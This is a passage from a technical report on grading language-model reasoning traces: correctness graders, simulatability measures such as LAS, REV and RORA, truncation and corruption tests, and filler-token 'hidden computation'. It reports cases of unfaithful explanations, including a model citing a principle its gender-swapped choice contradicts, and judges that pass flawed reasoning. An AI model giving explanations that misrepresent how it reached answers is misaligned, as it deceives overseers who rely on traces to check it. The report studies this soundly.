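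If *r* is the reasoning sequence, the training examples add three terms to the loss: −log *p*(*r* | *x*), −log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) and −log *p*(*e* | *x*, *r*). The last two terms depend on *r*, so copying from *r* helps the model lower both.

Cahlik and colleagues first trained five models on answers and explanations without the shared sequence. On the decision-tree task, 97.5% to 99.5% of the explanations ended in the right class, but only 45% to 52% of the answers were right, about what guessing would give. The models had learned to work through the tree when explaining, but this did not improve their answers. Most of this report concerns the reverse pattern, right answers with poor reasoning, but this result shows how unrelated a model's explanations and answers can be, even when it learns both.

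With the shared sequence, the answer and the explanation agreed at least 99.5% of the time. Answer accuracy rose to between 71.5% and 87.5%, but explanation accuracy fell to the same range, because both repeated the errors in the sequence. When the researchers randomly changed decisions in one model's sequences, almost all the changes carried over into both its answers and explanations.

This is good evidence that the sequence influenced both outputs. But the decision-tree task especially favored copying, because the models couldn't answer directly. On a simpler task about mortgage applications, models without the shared sequence already answered 81% to 86.5% of questions correctly, so a model could more easily bypass the sequence there. The design also doesn't prevent a model from learning wrong reasoning in the training data and passing it on to both outputs.

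### Why meaningless text might still help

According to the derivation, swapped traces can't give the model any information about the answer. They might still help in other ways, and researchers have suggested several.

One is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so additional tokens let it do more before it answers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models from scratch on a puzzle that asks whether any three items in a list of numbers add up to zero, using arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. With a row of dots before the answer, the models reached 100% accuracy, while models that had to answer immediately failed. The researchers explain that the model can use each dot to add up one pair of items, then check whether a third item brings the total to zero.

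The models learned to use the dots only when Pfau and colleagues mixed in training examples whose written working divided the puzzle into parts the model could compute in parallel. Ordinary traces, in which each step depends on the one before, were not enough. Dots are also less powerful than written working, because with dots the model can't write down an intermediate result and read it back.

Commercial models of the time gained nothing from such filler, but some newer ones do. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3, with no special training for this, improved from 54% to about 72% on questions that combine a fact with an addition, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. On systems of equations it improved from 31% to 61%. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, and scrambled sequences helped less. A large Qwen model gained a little on one kind of question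 and nothing on the addition questions.

The evidence is weaker for fine-tuned models. Wadhwa and colleagues put a meaningless token before the answer in GPT-2's training examples and varied the number of repetitions. Accuracy rose with more repetitions, levelled off after about 11 and later fell. It was never as high as with real explanations.

Flawed traces may also help by teaching format. They can teach a model to break a problem into steps and state the answer clearly, and a capable student may then fill in the steps correctly from what it already knows. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that traces from weaker models, even structurally flawed ones, could improve stronger students. This fits the idea but doesn't isolate the effect of format, since such traces also contain plenty of correct reasoning.

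Finally, the extra text may act as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to rate how natural a conversation sounds. The training examples had a score alone, a score and a real explanation, or a score and random words in place of the explanation. The table averages their reported squared errors over seven test sets.

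| Text that accompanied the score | Average squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 6% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 14% |
| Random words from explanations with the same score | 0.0150 | 16% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 31% |

Random words from the explanations gave roughly half the benefit of real explanations, which Shah and colleagues attribute to regularisation. But these words still show the model the vocabulary that people use to discuss conversations, and in the score-matched version they are also related to the right answer, like the key words that helped GPT-2. Dictionary words are a better test of pure noise, and they gave only a small improvement on average and none on several of the test sets. Regularisation also fits less well with the timing, because Shah and colleagues observed that models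 trained on scores alone often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, but the errors in the table come from models that had made only one pass.

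## Grading whether an explanation is correct

A program can grade an answer by comparing it with an answer key, but explanations rarely have one. Many sound explanations lead to the same answer, and two of them may share few words. Researchers therefore need a separate grader for explanations, and each kind of grader tends to make particular errors.

### Checking by program

Grading is most reliable when a task has strict rules. In the maze experiments described later, a program replays each trace of a search algorithm called A* and reports any step the algorithm doesn't allow. A formal checker like this gives the same result every time. Its errors mostly come from format, since it may reject a harmless step it can't parse. It also needs a task whose steps are fully specified. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct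 Reasoning in Base LLMs*, note that formal checkers work for artificial puzzles but are hard to apply to looser reasoning in mathematics and code.

In ordinary word problems, a program can still check some of the sub-steps. For the baker's rolls, it could recompute every equation and would flag both 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 20 = 28. But it would pass a solution with the steps 4 + 12 = 16 and 16 + 12 = 28, because the equations are true and the answer is right, even though the reasoning is nonsense. It would also flag 4 × 12 = 46 in a solution that corrects the mistake on the next line. Such checks catch false statements but usually miss steps that are true and irrelevant.

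### Judging by another model

Most explanations are free text, so researchers often use a second model to grade them. Its grades can differ widely from those of experts. In the medical study described earlier, the grading model was much stricter than the clinical experts.

Wen and colleagues had a small DeepSeek model judge solutions to competition mathematics problems. It sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution, so they ran it several times on each one and reported results under three rules, which required at least one pass, a majority of passes, or a pass every time. The table shows how these rules behave for a hypothetical judge that passes 90% of sound solutions and 20% of flawed ones, assuming its errors are independent across runs.

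| Rule | Sound traces passed | Flawed traces passed |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 20% |
| At least one pass in three | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Three passes in three | 72.9% | 0.8% |

Running the judge repeatedly helps only with errors that vary from run to run. If the judge always overlooks an exception to a theorem, it will pass the same flawed proof every time, even under the strictest rule. Wen and colleagues also checked some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, and they acknowledge that it sometimes accepts flawed reasoning and sometimes rejects correct reasoning.

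A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question it has to answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, studied models that look at an image and decide whether it persuasively conveys a message such as "Make coffee at home". They graded each explanation on whether it supports the model's own verdict and on whether its claims fit the image. On the first question, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.992, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

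GPT-5 did badly at checking claims against the image, with a balanced accuracy of 57.1%. This measure averages the share of good explanations that a judge passes and the share of bad ones that it rejects, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%. For example, GPT-5 accepted a mention of "security personnel" when the image showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. When it split each explanation into separate facts and checked every one, its balanced accuracy rose to 65.3%, but it then rejected many interpretations that people accepted.

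The researchers later wrote stricter instructions, added five worked examples and switched to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy rose to 80.1%, but the cause of the improvement is unclear because they made all three changes at once. They then tested this judge on 300 new explanations. It rejected 33 of the 271 that people accepted and passed 9 of the 29 that people rejected, so it agreed with people on 258. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people on 271. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of a judge when most explanations are good.

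Errors like these also distort comparisons between models. On those 300 cases, the judge passed 87.8% of the good explanations and 31.0% of the bad ones. If a share *s* of a model's explanations is good, the judge will on average pass 0.878*s* + 0.310(1 − *s*) of them. A model with 90% good explanations would appear to have 82%, and a model with 50% would appear to have 59%, so the true gap of 40 percentage points would shrink to 23. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models, which may not hold if one writes more convincingly.

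### Whether a right answer makes the judge lenient

A judge that sees a right answer might read the steps before it less critically. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) therefore hid the stated final answer when grading traces for GSM8K word problems. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, assessed each step using only the problem and the preceding steps. It judged 94 of 100 traces correct before the model being tested was fine-tuned on chemistry and 92 of 100 afterward. The researchers didn't repeat the grading with the answer visible, so their study doesn't measure how much leniency hiding it prevented.

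Ling and colleagues found that the answer did not consistently help models spot errors, but that doesn't show whether the answer made them more lenient. Park and colleagues' evidence on people is more suggestive, because people tended to report fewer errors when they agreed with a verdict.

Hiding the answer from the judge takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it can't remove the problem entirely. The last step of a trace often contains the answer, and a capable judge can solve an easy question itself. A judge that can't solve the question may also need the answer to notice that the reasoning is wrong.

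### Expert readers

Experts can recognise errors that take specialist knowledge to spot, but they are expensive and disagree with one another. Lee, Kim and colleagues estimate that three human graders cost about $0.60 per explanation, compared with $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra. Three of the researchers graded the explanations used to test the first judges. They agreed almost completely on whether an explanation supported the verdict, but all three agreed in only 88.9% of cases on whether it fitted the image.

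*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential example of expert grading. It tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer, each in its own section. Nine physicians graded these sections against the journal's official answers and explanations.

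GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, while the physicians answered 77.8% correctly without reference materials and 95.2% with them. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's right answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The image description was flawed for 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning for 12.4% and the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right eye condition without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar one.

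Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had further physicians grade 34 of the cases, the kappa between graders was 0.470 for image descriptions, 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning. Agreement was lowest for image descriptions, where graders found the most flaws. Across specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws behind GPT-4V's right answers, with a rank correlation of 0.917. There were only nine specialties, and their questions differed, but the pattern suggests that weaker graders missed some flaws. Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so we can't tell whether a flaw rate of 35.5% is high by human standards.

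Many later medical evaluations again graded answers rather than explanations. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* describes an earlier radiology study in which GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 8.3% with images alone to 29.1% when the prompt supplied context, while the model often fabricated findings. The paper also cites evidence that written descriptions contributed most to performance. These results fit the weakness in image reading that Jin and colleagues found, although a low score with images alone doesn't show how many right answers had bad explanations. The study by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, did grade explanations.

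### The joint table

Once every answer and explanation has a grade, a two-by-two table like the one for the baker's rolls can show counts instead of examples. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives valid explanations for 76 of its right answers, and model B for only 8. Each also gives valid explanations for 2 of its 20 wrong answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
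| Right answer, valid explanation | 76 | 8 |
| Right answer, invalid explanation | 4 | 72 |
| Wrong answer, valid explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid explanation | 18 | 18 |
| Answer accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of right answers with valid explanations | 95% | 10% |
| Share of valid explanations with right answers | 97% | 80% |
| Share of all cases right on both | 76% | 8% |

The share of right answers that have valid explanations matters most to a developer who keeps only training examples with right answers. This filter would keep 80 examples from each model, of which 4 from model A and 72 from model B would have invalid explanations. The share of valid explanations that come with right answers matters more to someone who has checked an explanation and wants to know whether to trust the answer. Model B still scores 80% on that measure, which excludes the 90 cases in which its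 explanation was invalid.

The measure hardest to misread is the share of all cases in which both the answer and the explanation are correct. GPT-4V answered 169 of 207 cases correctly, but about 60 of those answers had a flawed explanation, so both were correct in about 109 cases, or 53%.

Two separate averages can't replace the table. If 80 of 100 answers are right and 78 of 100 explanations are valid, as for model A, anywhere from 58 to 78 cases could have both a right answer and a valid explanation.

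The method of averaging also matters when a model answers each question several times. Suppose it gives 10 right answers to one question, 9 of them with sound traces, and a single right answer to another, with an unsound trace. Overall, 9 of the 11 right answers, or 82%, have sound traces. Wen and colleagues instead calculate the share for each question, here 90% and 0%, and average the shares, which gives 45%. Their method gives every question equal weight, so a single lucky answer to a hard question can change the result a good deal.

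### Scores for several attempts

Researchers often let a model try a problem more than once. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace, commonly called a "chain of thought" (CoT), are correct.

Suppose a model writes *n* solutions to a problem, of which *r* have the right answer and *v* have both the right answer and a correct trace. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If K of the solutions are picked at random,

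Pass@K = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, K) / C(*n*, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*n* − *v*, K) / C(*n*, K)

The fraction in each formula is the probability that all K picks fail. For example, if 6 of 10 solutions have the right answer and 3 of those 6 also have sound reasoning, there are 45 ways to pick two solutions. In 6 of these pairs, both answers are wrong, so Pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 0.87. CoT-Pass@2 also counts the 3 right answers with unsound reasoning as failures. The 7 failures form 21 pairs, so the score is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. A benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

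The two scores differ most for a model that gets right answers by luck. The model in the earlier example, which can only guess and has a 2% chance of success on each try, scores about 73% on Pass@64 and zero on CoT-Pass@64. Wen and colleagues introduced the stricter CoT-Pass@K because Pass@K results seemed to show that reinforcement learning did little to improve reasoning. A later section covers that dispute.

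The judge's errors matter more as K grows, because a model gets credit if even one flawed trace passes. Suppose 20 of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer, all with flawed traces, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of such traces. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Requiring each trace to pass three runs of the judge would reduce this to about 0.25% if the runs were independent. The all-passes version of CoT-Pass@K is therefore the most informative at large K, although it also rejects more sound traces.

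### When the traces disappear

An explanation can be graded only if the model writes one. Twist and colleagues studied four small models that normally write a reasoning trace between markers before they answer. They fine-tuned the models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose example responses had no trace, and tested them on 256 others. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, contained some text and could be separated from the answer. This measures only whether a trace is well formed, so a trace full of errors would pass.

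| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Valid traces before | Valid traces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% | 54.1% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% | 54.5% | 57.4% | 0.2% |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% | 53.5% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% | 19.9% | 83.6% | 59.2% |

Three of the models became much more accurate while their separate traces almost completely disappeared. Before fine-tuning, 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces were incomplete, and its accuracy among responses with complete traces was 39.6%, so part of its gain probably came from finishing its responses. The results don't show that the models stopped explaining their answers, since the chemistry responses they learned from still included an explanation before the final answer.

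The change occurred because the loss included the empty pair of markers in Qwen's training examples, so fine-tuning made Qwen more likely to close the trace as soon as it had opened it. When the researchers excluded the empty trace from the loss, 81.4% of Qwen's traces were valid after training, but its accuracy reached only 42.8%. Training it on traces from GPT-5-mini raised these figures to 99.2% and 50.8%. However, GPT-5-mini was given the correct response when it wrote those traces, so many of them may be justifications of a known answer, and checking their format can't detect that.

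The chemistry training also made Qwen worse at word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.3% to 79.5%, and its share of valid traces fell from 98.4% to 60.2%. The share of all responses with both a valid trace and a right answer fell from 95% to 59%. But accuracy among responses with a valid trace rose from 96.8% to 98.4%, so someone who looked only at those responses would think the model had improved.

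### Valid explanations for wrong answers

In arithmetic, if every step of an explanation is true and the steps lead to the stated answer, that answer must be right. Judgements about persuasion are less strict, and Lee, Kim and colleagues found many valid explanations for wrong answers in that area. They counted an explanation as valid if it supported the model's verdict and its claims fitted the image. They fine-tuned four small models on explanations from larger ones and compared them with the original models, which they asked to reason before answering. The table shows averages over the four models.

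| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid explanation | 32.9% | 58.9% |
| Right answer, invalid explanation | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Wrong answer, valid explanation | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Wrong answer, invalid explanation | 21.8% | 5.9% |

Fine-tuning improved both answers and explanations, but afterwards a valid explanation was almost useless as a sign of a right answer. The fine-tuned models answered correctly in 74.7% of cases with valid explanations and 74.2% of all cases. Before fine-tuning, the figures were about 60% and 56%. The likely reason is that the grading doesn't cover the strength of the argument. An explanation that points to a coffee machine in the image can be accurate and support the verdict "persuasive", even if the rest of the image would put people off making coffee at home.

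Grading only the final answer missed explanations that contradicted a correct answer. In one set of results from a model trained with a reward for the final answer, 21 explanations contradicted the model's answer, and 17 of those answers were correct. For an image about keeping flammable items away from a gas stove, the model's explanation was that the picture conveyed the message effectively, but its final answer was "No", which was correct.

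## Testing whether an explanation supports the answer and was used to reach it

Suppose a model has seen the baker's problem so often that it remembers the answer, 28. It may still write 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 20 = 28 first. The working is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without it. Another model might wrongly write 4 × 12 = 46, then 46 − 20 = 26, and answer 26 because that was the last number it wrote. Grading the working as correct or incorrect can't show whether the model used it to reach the answer.

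Researchers test whether an explanation supports an answer by giving the explanation to a reader, who has to predict the answer. They test whether the model used the explanation by shortening or changing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

### Predicting the answer from the explanation

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer, a person or another model, can predict its answers. The simplest score is the share of answers that the observer predicts correctly after reading the question and the explanation. But an explanation that only states the answer, such as "the answer is printer", can get a perfect score, because any observer who reads it will predict "printer". The observer might also have guessed the answer from the question alone, in which case the explanation added nothing.

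Peter Hase and colleagues designed *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, or LAS, to deal with both problems. Call the question *x*, the explanation *e* and the model's answer *ŷ*. Write 1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] for a number that is 1 if the observer predicts the answer from the question and explanation together, and 0 if not. The gain from an explanation is

gain = 1[*ŷ* | *x*, *e*] − 1[*ŷ* | *x*]

It is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. An explanation "leaks" if the observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. LAS averages the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the midpoint:

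LAS = ½ (average gain without leakage + average gain with leakage)

In this invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak.

| | Leaking (80) | Not leaking (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the question alone | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Predicted from question and explanation | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Gain in percentage points | +50 | −20 | +36 |

LAS is only 15, even though the observer's accuracy (86%) and the overall gain (36 points) are both high. The score is low because the explanations that don't give away the answer mislead the observer, and they count for half the score.

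The correction can reverse a ranking. On commonsense questions, Hase and colleagues tested a model that explained its answers after choosing them. Their observer, a small language model, predicted 92.3% of the answers when given these explanations and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS score of −1.3, while the human ones scored 14.7.

LAS doesn't penalize explanations for leaking the answer, since good explanations often make it obvious. The researchers estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. The remaining 3% in e-SNLI determine half of the score, which makes it fragile, and if every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined. Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't avoid the problem of leakage, because the best predictor of a high rating from crowdworkers was whether the explanation gave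 away the answer. Their ratings also did not follow LAS.

### Discounting restated answers

A later measure compares each explanation with an empty one. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, first turn the question and answer into a plain statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model to predict the answer from this statement and another to predict it from the statement and the explanation together. If *b* is the statement, *r* the explanation and *y* the answer, the score is

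REV = log *p*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *b*)

Suppose the statement alone gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.80. An explanation that raises it to 0.95 scores 0.17, one that leaves it unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.60 scores −0.29. On the ECQA explanations, the empty statements scored low on REV but quite high on LAS. An explanation of a wrong answer can also have a positive REV if it adds new information that supports that answer.

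Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *RORA* that the plain statement already contains the answer, which may leave almost no uncertainty for a good explanation to reduce. Their measure tries to ignore the parts of an explanation that give away the answer. A small model predicts answers from the explanations alone, and the researchers identify the words it relies on. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. The researchers then train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using the words that changed. The RORA score is the average log probability this evaluator gives the right answer when it has the explanation, minus the average from a model that sees only the question.

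They tested the measures on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation lists the facts that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. A good measure should score such facts well above a restatement, and the score should barely change when someone adds "The answer is True."

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS |
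|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined |

The scales differ, so only scores within the same column can be compared. RORA is the only one of the three that ranks the explanations as intended. On commonsense questions, it gave ECQA explanations 1.30, CoS-E explanations 0.398 and plain restatements 0.325. CoS-E explanations scored only slightly higher than restatements, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that most CoS-E explanations add no knowledge. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with human judgements was only 0.36, but this was higher than REV's 0.05.

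None of these measures tests whether an explanation is true. The baker's original explanation, in which 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 20 = 28, would help an observer predict 28 and could score well. False or misleading text can also lead a reader to the wrong answer. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) had models write explanations of why a correct label might not hold, masked words that revealed the label, and gave the explanations to other models to read. On e-SNLI, the readers' average accuracy was 50% without explanations, fell to 42% with the contrary explanations from two of the models, and rose to 60% with those from a third. On a test of cause and effect, none of the three sets lowered average accuracy. A contrary explanation may therefore mislead a reader or contain enough useful information to help.

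### Predicting answers to related questions

Another way to avoid leakage is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different question. An observer who knows only that the model diagnosed heart disease in one patient can't be sure of its diagnosis for a slightly older patient, but a good explanation of the model's reasons should help predict it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, covering subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

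normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an increase from 80% to 85% is 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides.

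But about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

These cases probably favour explanations, because each involves two possible answers and a short list of features. Open-ended behaviour is harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find odd responses, many of them in real user conversations, and test their causes by editing the prompts. Gemma, for instance, misread a small program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error only once in 30 attempts.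 The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text, with mixed results.

Prediction tests also can't show that a model used its explanation to reach the answer, because an explanation written after the answer can still be accurate. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

### Cutting the trace short

A more direct test is to stop the model partway through its trace and make it answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, do this after every token. Suppose the trace has *T* tokens. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after seeing the question and the first *k* tokens, and *p*_T the probability after the whole trace. Causal importance is the average difference between the two:

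causal importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or something else, so

JS(*p*, *p*′) = H((*p* + *p*′)/2) − ½H(*p*) − ½H(*p*′)

where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.69 for complete opposites. The table gives an invented example with four cuts.

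| | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Full trace | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Model already knows the answer | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

A score near zero means that the answer was almost settled before the trace began, so the trace contributed little to it. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret because they depend on when the answer becomes clear. If the first model added four steps to check its result and its probability stayed at 0.95, its score would fall by half, even though the original steps mattered just as much.

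A text can get a high score without making sense. Pfau and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use a row of dots for hidden computation. Cutting such a row short could change the answer a lot, even though the dots are useless to a reader.

### Answering from the trace alone

Yu and colleagues therefore added a test of sufficiency. They delete the answer from the trace and give what remains to a second model, which they call the verifier. It answers once with the question and once without. If *q* is the question, *t*′ the trace without the answer, and *v* the verifier's answer,

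sufficiency = 1 if *v*(*q*, *t*′) = *v*(*t*′), and 0 otherwise

The score for a task is the average over its traces. For the baker's problem, "4 trays of 12 make 48, and 20 are sold" is sufficient because the verifier can work out 28 without the question. "Find the total, then subtract the rolls sold" is not, because it leaves out the numbers. In the researchers' examples, geometry traces with explicit slopes and line equations scored well on both tests. Traces for matrix puzzles often listed the operations without showing any intermediate matrix, and scored poorly on both.

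Yu and colleagues call the sufficiency test permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. The formula also doesn't require the verifier's answer to match the model's or to be correct. Suppose the working is 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 20 = [deleted]. A verifier that follows the working both with and without the question answers 26 each time, and the trace passes. If it notices the mistake when it sees the question, it answers 28 with the question and 26 without it, and the trace fails.

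A trace can also pass by repeating the question, because the verifier can then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues use a stricter version of the test that also removes paraphrases of the question. The stricter version matters most when developers reward sufficiency in training. A later section covers that kind of training and the effect of ordinary outcome rewards on both scores.

A trace can affect the answer and still misrepresent how the model uses it. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps justify each later one. They measure how much information the model takes from the justifying steps, *D*₂, and how much additional information it takes from the other earlier steps, *D*₁. The share of dependence that the trace doesn't disclose is *D*₁/(*D*₁ + *D*₂). On mathematics and questions that combine several facts, this share was only weakly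 or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. Keeping only traces with right answers is therefore unlikely to remove undisclosed dependence reliably.

### Corrupting a finished trace

Many studies put errors into a finished trace, give it back to a model with the question, and measure how far accuracy falls. Gabriel Garcia's *The Last Word Often Wins* found a serious problem with this method. Traces for standard mathematics tests usually end with a line such as "The answer is 28", which a model can copy without using anything before it.

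Garcia gave two Qwen models GSM8K traces in all four combinations of correct or corrupted reasoning with a right or wrong answer line. He corrupted the reasoning by swapping arithmetic operations and changing numbers.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
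| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line affected the models' accuracy more than the reasoning did. Bad reasoning lowered accuracy by at most five points when the answer line was right. Sound reasoning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line was wrong, but the models still reached the right answer only some of the time.

Stating the answer in the trace confounds studies that try to locate the important steps. When Garcia corrupted the last third of ordinary GSM8K traces, the 3B model's accuracy fell by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. After he removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the method had mostly found where the answer was written. On artificial problems whose traces never restated the answer, the pattern reversed, and the accuracy of another small model,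 Phi-3-mini, fell by 77 points when he corrupted the first third.

Garcia recommends that researchers check that the model does much better with the trace than with the question alone, record where the answer appears, and corrupt each part of the trace separately. If the answer always appears in the same place, they should also repeat the test with the answer removed. Removing it can introduce new errors. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, a 7B model put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but accuracy was still much lower than with the answer line.

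The problem seems to shrink in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer every time at 7B but only 1% of the time at 32B. The trend isn't perfectly regular, since the newer Qwen3 still followed the wrong answer 48% of the time at 14B. Garcia tested nothing larger than 32B, so we can't safely assume that a frontier model would behave like the 3B one or that it would be immune.

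A model may need the reasoning steps to find an answer even if it only copies the answer line when given a finished trace. Garcia had the 3B model write its own traces and stopped it after each step. It answered 2% of questions correctly after one step, 14% after two and 56% after a complete trace. But when he replaced the final answer in these traces with a wrong one, the model followed it 69% of the time, about as often as with traces from the test set. Corrupting a finished trace therefore measures how a model reads the trace, which may differ from how it used the trace to find the answer.

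### Changing an explanation for a second model

In many AI systems, one model passes an explanation to another model that checks the answer. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how the explanation affects the second model. For each of 400 questions that require facts from several passages, they gave a DeepSeek model the passages, a proposed answer and an explanation. The model had to give a final answer and judge whether the evidence supported the output. They varied only the explanation, using the original, a harmless paraphrase, a version with a wrong key detail, such as a name or date, or a version that pointed to a different answer.

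The table shows how often the model's output differed from its output with the original explanation.

| | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support judgement, paraphrase | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Support judgement, wrong detail | 41% | 34% | 55% |
| Support judgement, different answer implied | 42.5% | 35% | 51% |
| Final answer, wrong detail | 6.5% | 2% | 15% |
| Final answer, different answer implied | 12% | 9% | 30% |

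The corrupted explanations changed support judgements much more often than final answers. Leaving out the explanation changed accuracy by no more than one point. Explanations had little effect on final answers partly because the model already had the evidence and a proposed answer. When Zhang and Wu removed the proposed answer on one set of questions, final answers changed more often, but still less often than support judgements.

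These figures come from a prompt that included an instruction to check the explanation. Without that instruction, corrupted explanations changed the support judgement in 10% to 22% of cases. Even with the instruction, they changed a DeepSeek-R1 model's judgement in only 2% to 8% of cases.

A changed judgement can be correct. If the explanation is part of the output, a checker should reject a right answer that comes with a false explanation. But you can't tell from a single verdict whether the answer or the explanation failed. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on HotpotQA, the model accepted 90% of the answers that came with a wrong detail but only 12% of their explanations.

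Separate verdicts on the answer and the explanation also caught errors that the single verdict had missed. With a single verdict, the checker accepted 16 outputs in a sample of 42 valid corruptions. On HotpotQA, it accepted 66 outputs with a wrong detail, and the separate check flagged the explanation in 54 of them. A developer who wants to filter out right answers with wrong explanations should therefore ask the checker to judge the answer and the explanation separately.

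### Which test detects which fault

No single test shows both whether an explanation supports the answer and whether the model used it to reach that answer. Only the separate check of explanations against the evidence tests directly for false statements, so evaluators need to combine the other tests with the correctness grading described earlier.

| Test | Fault it can detect | Fault it can miss |
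|---|---|---|
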